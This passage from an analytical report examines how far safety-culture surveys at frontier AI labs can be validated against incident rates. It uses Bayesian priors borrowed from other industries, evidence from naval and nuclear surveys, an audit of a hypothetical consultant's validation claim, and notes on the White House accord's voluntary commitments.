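Converted back to a correlation, the estimate is r = -0.30. The posterior standard deviation is 1/√50.4 = 0.14, so the 95% interval is from -0.53 to -0.03. The labs supply 6/50.4, or 12%, of the weight.

The next table repeats this for other priors with the same centre. The second column gives the number of organisations that would provide as much information as each prior.

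| Standard deviation of the prior (z scale) | Organisations it is worth | Weight of the nine labs | Posterior estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 47 | 12% | -0.30 | -0.53 to -0.03 |
| 0.24 | 20 | 26% | -0.35 | -0.65 to 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 49% | -0.44 | -0.77 to 0.09 |
| No prior information | 0 | 100% | -0.60 | -0.90 to 0.11 |

The middle value of 0.24 comes from Beus and colleagues and combines their spread of 0.21 with the uncertainty about their average, converted to the z scale. Their 448 groups therefore provide only about as much evidence about a new industry as 20 organisations would. Studying thousands more groups would raise that number only to about 23, because the remaining uncertainty is about how far a new industry departs from the average.

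A prior with a standard deviation of 0.15 is hard to justify on those figures. It would be reasonable only if AI were more like the industries already studied than those industries are like one another.

That narrow prior largely determines the conclusion. It gives a 96% probability that better culture goes with fewer incidents before any lab is surveyed, and the data from the nine labs raise it to 99%. If the labs had shown no correlation, the estimate would be -0.22. If they had shown a correlation of +0.60, with the better-scored labs having many more incidents, it would still be -0.14. With a prior standard deviation of 0.40, the same two results would give -0.13 and +0.21, so the data could at least change the sign of the estimate.

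More years of surveys help a little. If nine labs surveyed for five years are equivalent to about 13 independent observations, they supply ten units of information rather than six, and under the narrow prior the weight on the data rises from 12% to about 18%. Adjusting for lab size removes one unit.

The pull towards the prior usefully counteracts the significance filter. When the true correlation is -0.30, the average significant result from nine labs is -0.75, and the narrow prior shrinks this to -0.33. It does so only because the prior was centred near the true value.

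### Discounting the borrowed evidence

Most methods for borrowing evidence cautiously come from clinical trials. A company testing a drug can give fewer patients a placebo if it also uses placebo results from earlier trials. But the earlier patients may have differed from the new ones or received different care. Statisticians have worked on this problem since a 1976 paper by Stuart Pocock.

A power prior keeps the earlier result but weakens it by a factor α between 0 and 1. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Power priors for replication studies*, give its form for a normally distributed estimate:

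θ ~ Normal(earlier estimate, earlier variance / α)

The nuclear survey's average of -0.27 across 63 sites can serve as the earlier result. With α = 1, each site counts as much as an AI lab, and an observed -0.60 across nine labs gives a posterior of -0.30, with an interval from -0.50 to -0.07. With α = 0.1, ten sites count as one lab, the survey and the labs have equal weight, and the posterior is -0.45, with an interval from -0.78 to 0.08. The FDA rejects full weight in a similar case, because undiscounted results from adults would often overwhelm the data from a trial in children, whatever those data showed.

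α is easy to explain, but it is hard to say what value it should have. A link to the hierarchical model helps. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, worked out how the two correspond. With one earlier study and no other information about the mean:

α = earlier variance / (earlier variance + 2τ²)

Choosing α also means choosing τ, the spread between industries. For the nuclear survey, α is 0.27 if τ is 0.15 and 0.05 if τ is 0.40.

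The data can't reliably determine α either. Pawel and colleagues analysed a psychology experiment in which a large replication found exactly the same effect as the original, yet the 95% interval for α still ran from 0.12 to 1. *The Power Prior*, a review by Ibrahim, Chen and colleagues, recommends trying several values, including 0 and 1. It also describes a version with a separate α for each earlier dataset, so an AI study could give more weight to data on scrams and gas leaks than to data on sprained ankles.

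A meta-analytic predictive prior uses the hierarchical model directly. The analyst fits it to the other industries and takes its prediction for a new one as the prior for AI:

prior(θAI) = average of Normal(μ, τ²) over the posterior for μ and τ

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had recorded how more than 500 comparable patients responded without the drug. Response rates ranged from 12% to 37% across those trials, so the model's prior gave their data the weight of about 43 patients. That allowed the new trial to assign 24 patients to the drug and only six to placebo. Weber and colleagues stress that with fewer than five earlier trials, the choice of prior for τ, the variation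 between trials, is crucial.

One of the six placebo patients responded, which agreed with the prior. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) calculates what would have happened if four of the six had responded. The posterior response rate would have been 31%, with an interval from 19% to 44%, even though 67% of the trial's own placebo patients would have responded. The prior's 43 borrowed patients would have outweighed the six in the trial. Nine labs provide only six units of information, so a prior that strong would outweigh their data too.

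The usual protection is a robust mixture, which leaves room for the possibility that the earlier evidence is irrelevant:

prior(θAI) = (1 − w) × predictive prior + w × vague prior

Here w is the probability that the other industries say nothing about AI. After the data arrive, the weights shift towards whichever part predicted them better. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture priors for replication studies*, give the formula, which in terms of odds is:

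new odds of relevance = old odds × (density of the result under the predictive prior / density under the vague prior)

Both densities allow for the sampling error in the labs' result. In principle the data then determine how much to borrow, but nine labs are too few for this to work well. Suppose w is 20%, the predictive part is the narrow prior from the table, and the vague part is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. An observed correlation of -0.60 is more than twice the prior's -0.25, yet it raises the probability of relevance from 80% to 88%, because chance alone could easily produce that gap. An observed +0.60 lowers it only to 53%. With 63 labs, the same result would lower it to below 0.1%.

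With an observed correlation of -0.60, the mixture gives a posterior of about -0.33, with an interval from -0.72 to -0.02. Its long tail towards stronger correlations is an improvement on the narrow prior. Newer methods adjust the weights using other measures of conflict, but *WOW* (2025) gives an example in which these methods still borrow too much. For nine labs, it is probably better to fix w in advance and show the result for several values than to estimate it from the data.

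### Validity generalisation

Personnel psychologists faced a similar question about hiring tests. In the mid-twentieth century, many thought a test had to be validated afresh in each workplace, because the correlation between test scores and job performance seemed to vary so much between them. In the 1970s Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation was noise from small samples and unreliable measurement. If so, an employer with 30 workers could rely on evidence from other workplaces instead of running a study too small to be useful. Schmidt and Hunter called this validity generalisation.

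Beus and colleagues used the same method, so its rules of thumb apply to their results. Under one rule, differences between studies count as noise if statistical artefacts explain at least 75% of the variation. For safety climate and later injuries, artefacts explained 37%. Under another rule, a test generalises if at least 90% of the true correlations lie on the right side of zero. With an average correlation of -0.24 and a spread of 0.21, the 90% boundary is +0.03, so safety climate narrowly fails.

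Personnel psychologists also had an easier problem, because they could draw on many studies of similar jobs with the same kind of outcome, such as a supervisor's rating. An employer could see that a new clerical job was like the clerical jobs already studied. Nobody has studied a frontier AI lab, and the outcome would be new as well.

### Whether to pool at all

The best argument for pooling is that ignoring the other industries also means choosing a prior, one that treats a true correlation of +0.5 among AI labs as no more believable than -0.5 before any data are seen. Hardly anyone who has read the evidence from nuclear plants and oil installations thinks so. The reasons culture might matter, such as whether managers listen to bad news and whether staff dare to stop a job, don't seem limited to industries that run heavy machinery. And since there will never be 85 labs, an analysis that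 doesn't borrow from other industries would produce nothing useful for decades, while regulators and insurers kept making decisions without it.

Pooling also makes assumptions visible, because the weight given to each source of evidence is explicit and readers can dispute it. Without a model, a regulator who reads that nine labs showed "a promising trend" will combine that with vague memories of Chernobyl and aviation, and nobody can check how much weight each received.

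However, AI differs from the other industries in many ways that could matter. Its hazards are software failures and misuse rather than fire, pressure and radiation. Its workers are mostly researchers and engineers at desks, often new to the company. Its regulators are new, and in many places absent, whereas American nuclear sites have had inspectors for decades. Most of the outcomes borrowed from the other industries are injuries to workers, not catastrophes.

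The borrowed correlations come from staff questionnaires, so they can support a prior for a staff survey at AI labs but not for the grades that outside experts give to company documents, such as the grades in the AI Safety Index. Nobody has tested comparable grades in the other industries.

Confounding is the most serious objection, because more data do not fix it. Higgins and colleagues split the effect that a study measures into two parts:

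θi = true effect + bias

The random-effects model combines the effect of culture and the bias from confounding into one estimate. Suppose the true effect of culture corresponds to a correlation of -0.15, and that well-run, well-funded organisations both score higher and have fewer accidents, which adds -0.10. Pooling a hundred such studies gives a very precise estimate of -0.25. The bias in AI could also differ in size or direction from the bias in those studies. An analyst can widen the prior and move its centre to allow for this, but only by guessing the size of the bias.

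Pooling seems right for a staff survey, provided the prior is wide. A sensible minimum for the prior's spread is the 0.24 on the z scale that Beus and colleagues found, since the settings it describes are much more like one another than like AI. A value nearer 0.40 would allow for the differences in outcome and hazard. With either prior, an observed value of -0.60 gives an interval that includes zero.

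The FDA's advice to drug companies on choosing sources applies well here. The FDA asks companies to set the criteria for including earlier studies in advance and to justify each exclusion, so that nobody can select only the favourable ones. It also asks for the results under a range of reasonable priors.

### What a correlation of 0.25 is worth

A correlation is hard to act on directly. If scores and outcomes both follow roughly bell-shaped curves, the chance that the better-scored of two labs also has the better outcome is:

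½ + arcsin(r) / π

Here r is the size of a protective correlation, without its minus sign, and the arcsine is in radians. For r = 0.25 this gives 0.5 + 0.253/3.142 = 0.58, so the better-scored lab does better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nine labs form 36 pairs, and the scores would put about 21 of them in the right order. That is some help to an inspector deciding which lab to visit first, but far too little to justify exempting a lab from inspection.

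The posterior correlations convert to probabilities in the same way. With the narrow prior, an observed correlation of -0.60 across nine labs implies that the better-scored of two labs does better 60% of the time, with an interval from 51% to 68%. With a prior standard deviation of 0.40, the figure is 64%, with an interval from 47% to 78%.

These percentages apply to the outcome the study counted, usually precursor events. For severe events, the correlation might be only -0.09 because the scores are linked to them through precursors. At that correlation, the lab with the better score would have the lower risk about 53% of the time.

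## Judging a claim that a culture measure has been validated

An auditor, regulator or board member will probably never see the model behind a culture score, just one line stating that a survey "has been validated", followed by a sample size and a p-value. "Validated" can mean at least five different claims, and evidence for a weak one does not establish a stronger one.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

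| Claim | Data that would support it | Can the data exist with today's labs? |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are reliable | A few hundred careful answers from each lab | Yes, if labs cooperate |
| The scores differ between labs | The same questions, put to staff at several labs at the same time | Yes, though no one appears to have published such a survey |
| Within a lab, teams with better scores have fewer precursor events | Scores and incident counts for a few hundred teams | Yes, at large labs, for incidents that start in one team |
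| Labs with better scores later have fewer incidents | Scores and later incidents for about 85 labs | No. Nine labs would be enough only if the true correlation were about -0.8 or stronger |
| Labs with better scores have fewer severe events | About 68 severe events, if poor culture doubles the risk | No. At a rate of 1% per lab per year, they would take about 750 years to accumulate |

A survey can meet the first two standards and still predict nothing, as happened with the question about shutting equipment down in Payne and colleagues' study.

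The claim about teams is the strongest that today's labs could support. With ten respondents per team and a true correlation of -0.30, a study would need about 160 teams, or about 330 if each team had only four incidents on average. A lab with several thousand staff could run that study alone. It could use the result to decide which of its own teams to look at, but not to judge whether it is safer than its competitors.

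Better incident data would not be enough to validate a culture measure across labs. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These reports could make the incident counts more complete, but there would still be only about nine labs to compare.

### Careless answers in the naval survey

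Even reliability is harder to establish than it looks, because a large sample can contain many careless answers. In *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys*, O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues (2011) examined 110,014 questionnaires that US naval aircrew completed between 2000 and 2009. O'Connor and colleagues also compared answers to the same survey with squadrons' mishaps. The 2011 team had planned to identify which underlying attitudes the survey's 61 questions measured, so that researchers could then test whether the answers predicted mishaps. But their first check of the data found so many careless answers that they became the paper's subject.

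On 52 of the questions, 8.0% of the questionnaires had the same rating for every question, and another 24.9% had only two of the five possible ratings. More than half had the same rating for at least 40 of the 52.

Five other questions were reversed, so agreement was a bad sign. One asked whether respondents felt uncomfortable reporting a safety violation because of how people in their command would react. Respondents gave unfavourable answers to these reversed questions 16% of the time, compared with about 4.5% across the whole survey. O'Connor and colleagues think confusion explains at least part of the gap. The same confusion at an AI lab would make staff seem more afraid to speak up than they are.

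Respondents also varied their answers less over the years. The navy made the survey compulsory in October 2004, with two rounds a year. In 2000 the average respondent gave their most common rating to about 36 questions, and by 2009 to more than 40. People who finished faster varied their answers less. O'Connor and colleagues attribute the uniformity to tiredness, poor question design, the way the navy ran the survey and respondents' doubts that their answers mattered.

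People who give the same answer to every question can make a survey look more reliable than it is. Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability statistic, measures how consistent answers are across questions, so someone who ticks "agree" 52 times can raise it.

Careless answers do little harm to a comparison of labs if they are equally common everywhere, because they pull every lab's average towards the same point. They distort the comparison when some labs have more of them. Suppose the careful respondents at two labs both average 3.0 on a five-point scale, but 10% of respondents at one lab and 30% at the other give a 5 to everything. The labs' averages would be 3.2 and 3.6, and the gap would not reflect any difference in culture. A lab that tied bonuses to the survey could easily produce the higher figure.

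Buttrey, O'Connor and colleagues (2010), in *An Evaluation of the Construct Validity of the Command Safety Assessment Survey*, found no stable set of underlying attitudes in the full data. They then used completion times to pick out people who seemed to have thought about their answers, which left 2,344 questionnaires, or about 2%. They also dropped questions whose answers hardly varied. This left a stable set of 12 questions measuring two things, which they named personnel leadership and the integration of safety and operations. They recommended a shorter questionnaire and stricter screening.

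A reader given only the total number of responses can't tell how many respondents gave the same answer to every question, or whether the labs' order changes when those respondents are excluded, so both are worth asking about.

### Auditing an invented claim

A consultant might tell a board, "We validated our culture measure with a survey of 4,000 employees at eight labs (r = -0.75, p = 0.03)."

The numbers are at least consistent with one another. A correlation of -0.75 across eight labs gives p = 0.03, so the consultant correctly used the lab as the unit of analysis. If they had treated the 4,000 employees as separate observations, a p-value of 0.03 would correspond to a correlation of only about -0.03.

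The sample of 4,000 employees therefore supports only the claim that the scores are reliable. If the labs differ as much as American nuclear plants do, averages of 500 answers per lab would have a reliability of 0.97. But the consultant should also explain how those employees came to take part. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's workforce at 5,300, so 500 answers there would come from less than a tenth of the staff.

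The Future of Life Institute's Index covers nine companies, so a sample of eight leaves one out, and it matters which one. The four companies that did not answer the institute's own questionnaire also had the four lowest scores. Suppose the ninth lab's culture score and incident rate are both 1.5 standard deviations below the average of the other eight. Adding it would weaken the correlation from -0.75 to about -0.4, which is far from significant.

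The consultant doesn't name the outcome or say when it was counted. If the incidents came before the survey, they may have lowered the scores. For example, comparing an autumn 2026 survey with incidents from all of that year would count OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face twice, once as an incident and once in the answers of staff who had heard about it. If the culture measure also includes expert grades, the graders may have marked OpenAI down for the same attack.

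The p-value is valid only if the consultant ran a single test. There are 15 possible tests with five sub-scores and three kinds of incident. If the tests are independent, there is about a 37% chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck. With even two tests, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.025, and the result would not meet it.

Next, the board should ask to see the correlation recalculated with each lab left out in turn. With seven labs, a correlation must be at least about 0.75 in size to be significant, so dropping almost any lab could make the result non-significant. That alone is weak evidence against the measure, and the size of the correlation is more informative. If it stays between about -0.65 and -0.85 whichever lab is left out, the pattern does not depend on one company. If it falls to around zero without one particular lab, the consultant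 has found one unusual lab rather than a relation between culture and incidents.

Lab size could explain much of the rest. Suppose size has a correlation of 0.8 with the culture score and -0.6 with the incident rate. Adjusting for size would weaken the correlation between culture score and incident rate from -0.75 to -0.56. With eight labs and one control variable, that correlation would again need a magnitude of at least 0.75 to be statistically significant.

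The consultant used no prior and so ignored everything known about other industries. A correlation of -0.75 would be remarkable, since no correlation in the nuclear survey came close to it. If we add the prior based on Beus and colleagues' results, the estimate becomes -0.39, with an interval from -0.68 to almost exactly zero.

A Bayesian claim needs the same scrutiny. If the consultant instead reported a 99% probability that better culture goes with fewer incidents, the board should ask what the probability was before the survey. Under the narrow prior in the previous section, it was already 96%.

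### What to write instead of "validated"

Suppose the consultant has good answers to all of these questions except the one about size. The board could then accept a statement like this:

"Among eight labs surveyed in 2026, those with better safety climate scores recorded fewer incidents per million hours of agent work over the next three months (r = -0.75, 95% interval -0.95 to -0.10). Taking other industries into account, we estimate a correlation of about -0.4, with an interval from -0.7 to 0. Lab size may explain part of this correlation. We have no evidence about severe events."

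If the answers are poor, the consultant can still say that the survey measures staff perceptions reliably, provided that careless survey responses haven't inflated the reliability. Reliability is useful, but it does not establish predictive validity. Any claim the consultant makes should name the outcome, the period and the number of labs, because a measure can be valid for one purpose and useless for another.

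Most of the audit questions are hard to answer honestly after the fact, since a researcher may not remember every analysis they tried. A dated study plan, lodged with someone outside the team before the data arrive, settles them in advance. It should specify:

- the list of labs, including whether xAI or SpaceX is the lab, and what happens if one refuses or leaves the frontier
- one culture score, and the rule for discarding careless questionnaires
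- one outcome, with its exposure measure and a rule for counting incidents that share a cause
- the survey dates and the period for counting incidents
- the statistical test, at most one control variable, and the check that leaves out each lab in turn
- the prior, the reasons for its width, and the alternatives the team will also report
- a commitment to publish the estimate and its interval whatever they turn out to be

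The rule for discarding carelessly completed questionnaires is easy to overlook. Buttrey and colleagues had good reasons for keeping only 2% of their questionnaires, but a team that chose its cut-off after seeing the incident counts could pick whichever one gave the best correlation.

The plan should also state what result would count against the measure. A study with the narrow prior can't realistically produce such a result, and its funders should know this beforehand.

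### Uses that depend on prediction

How much evidence a culture measure needs depends on what people do with it. Ranking labs by safety requires evidence that the scores predict outcomes across labs, and that the gaps between labs' scores are larger than the measurement error. No existing data can provide the first kind of evidence.

Setting insurance prices also requires knowing how large the effect is. If the true correlation is -0.25, a lab whose score is one standard deviation above average can expect an incident rate a quarter of a standard deviation below average. An insurer who relied on the consultant's -0.75 would expect a reduction three times as large.

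Weak evidence from other industries may be enough to justify an extra inspection after a low score, since a mistake would only mean one unnecessary visit. Letting a high score reduce oversight is much riskier, because the scores may be almost unrelated to severe events.

All three uses also give labs a reason to seek good scores, and managers may coach their staff. The navy partly avoided this by giving each squadron's results only to its commanding officer, with combined figures from other squadrons for comparison. Answers still became more uniform over time, so confidentiality is not enough to keep people answering carefully.

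Other uses require only that the survey accurately record what staff think, not that its scores correlate with incidents. For example, a lab can find out whether its engineers know how to report a concern, whether managers and junior staff see the same problems, or whether a new whistleblowing channel has reached the people it was meant for.

### Surveys as a start to inquiry

John Carroll of MIT's Sloan School of Management argues in *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* that measurement should not be a survey's only purpose. Carroll regards every survey as an intervention too. Employees notice what their managers ask and what happens afterwards, and they infer whether anyone wants to hear bad news.

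The argument is based on a case at an American nuclear plant, where the vice president noticed in 1996 that some engineers were reluctant to speak in department meetings. Earlier that year, the regulator had closed another plant, Millstone, partly because of allegations that managers there had harassed employees who raised problems. The vice president set up a team, including Carroll, to survey the engineering department, and 115 of its 130 employees returned the questionnaire.

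The team used the answers not as results but to write questions for group interviews of four to ten people, with supervisors and other staff in separate groups. Interviewers took notes only on a flip chart that everyone could see.

Carroll's reason was that the ratings were ambiguous. For example, 85% of respondents agreed that too many people at the plant worried about blame for mistakes. Managers might have been too quick to blame people, but staff might also have been worrying unnecessarily or making too many mistakes. Half agreed that senior management made workers uncomfortable about raising concerns, including 25% of supervisors and managers and 53% of everyone else. Agreement ranged from 11% in the fuels department to 65% in design. Managers can use gaps like these to decide where to start asking questions, without knowing whether the gaps predict accidents.

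The project had some effect. At least two of the three senior managers who received private feedback tried to change behaviour that staff had found aggressive or overbearing, and in 1997 the plant set up a programme for employees' concerns.

The main objection to using an unvalidated survey is that it can falsely reassure people, as the same case also illustrates. The team told management that the department's safety culture was "essentially healthy". By Carroll's account, the vice president and plant manager "were reassured", and the plant treated the project as a one-time "snapshot". Carroll knew of no specific actions the departments took in response.

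The verdict that the plant's safety culture was healthy was based partly on 99% of respondents agreeing that safety and quality were as much their responsibility as anyone's. Almost everyone agreed with such statements in the 2010 nuclear survey too, so the figure is weak evidence about any one site. Carroll's team believed that nobody had established criteria for judging whether a safety culture is healthy. Carroll asks readers not to reassess the plant from a brief description. The verdict also drew on interviews and written examples and may have been right, but there was no way to check it.

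Only one of the three Norwegian offshore installations with a major close call had scored below average a year earlier, so good scores may have been falsely reassuring there too.

Carroll's argument is convincing for individual findings but not for overall verdicts. If 65% of a department say that senior managers make people uncomfortable about raising concerns, that is reason enough to investigate. Saying "the culture is healthy" implies that accidents are unlikely, and supporting that claim requires the evidence that nine labs can't supply. A board that commissions an unvalidated survey could ask for a list of problems and, six months later, a list of what changed, instead of an overall grade.

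### What the White House accord requires

None of the deadlines set so far under the White House accord calls for an assessment of culture. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists these dates and notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the accord had no enforcement mechanisms when the companies signed it in September.

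The controls concern the models themselves. According to the Jerusalem Post, the White House wants the controls to ensure that models don't access technical systems "in unexpected ways". Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor is to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

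An auditor could reasonably decide that this includes how staff behave, because a monitoring system doesn't work as intended if engineers ignore its alerts or are afraid to report what it finds. A staff survey is one way to look for such problems, but an auditor who skipped it would still meet the commitment.

Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what counts as independence. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules, but Desai's warning that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement applies well to culture surveys. A board could take a finding that the survey is reliable to mean that the lab is safe. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and to state what they examined and what they left out. For a culture survey, this would mean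 disclosing who paid for it and which of the five claims the data support.
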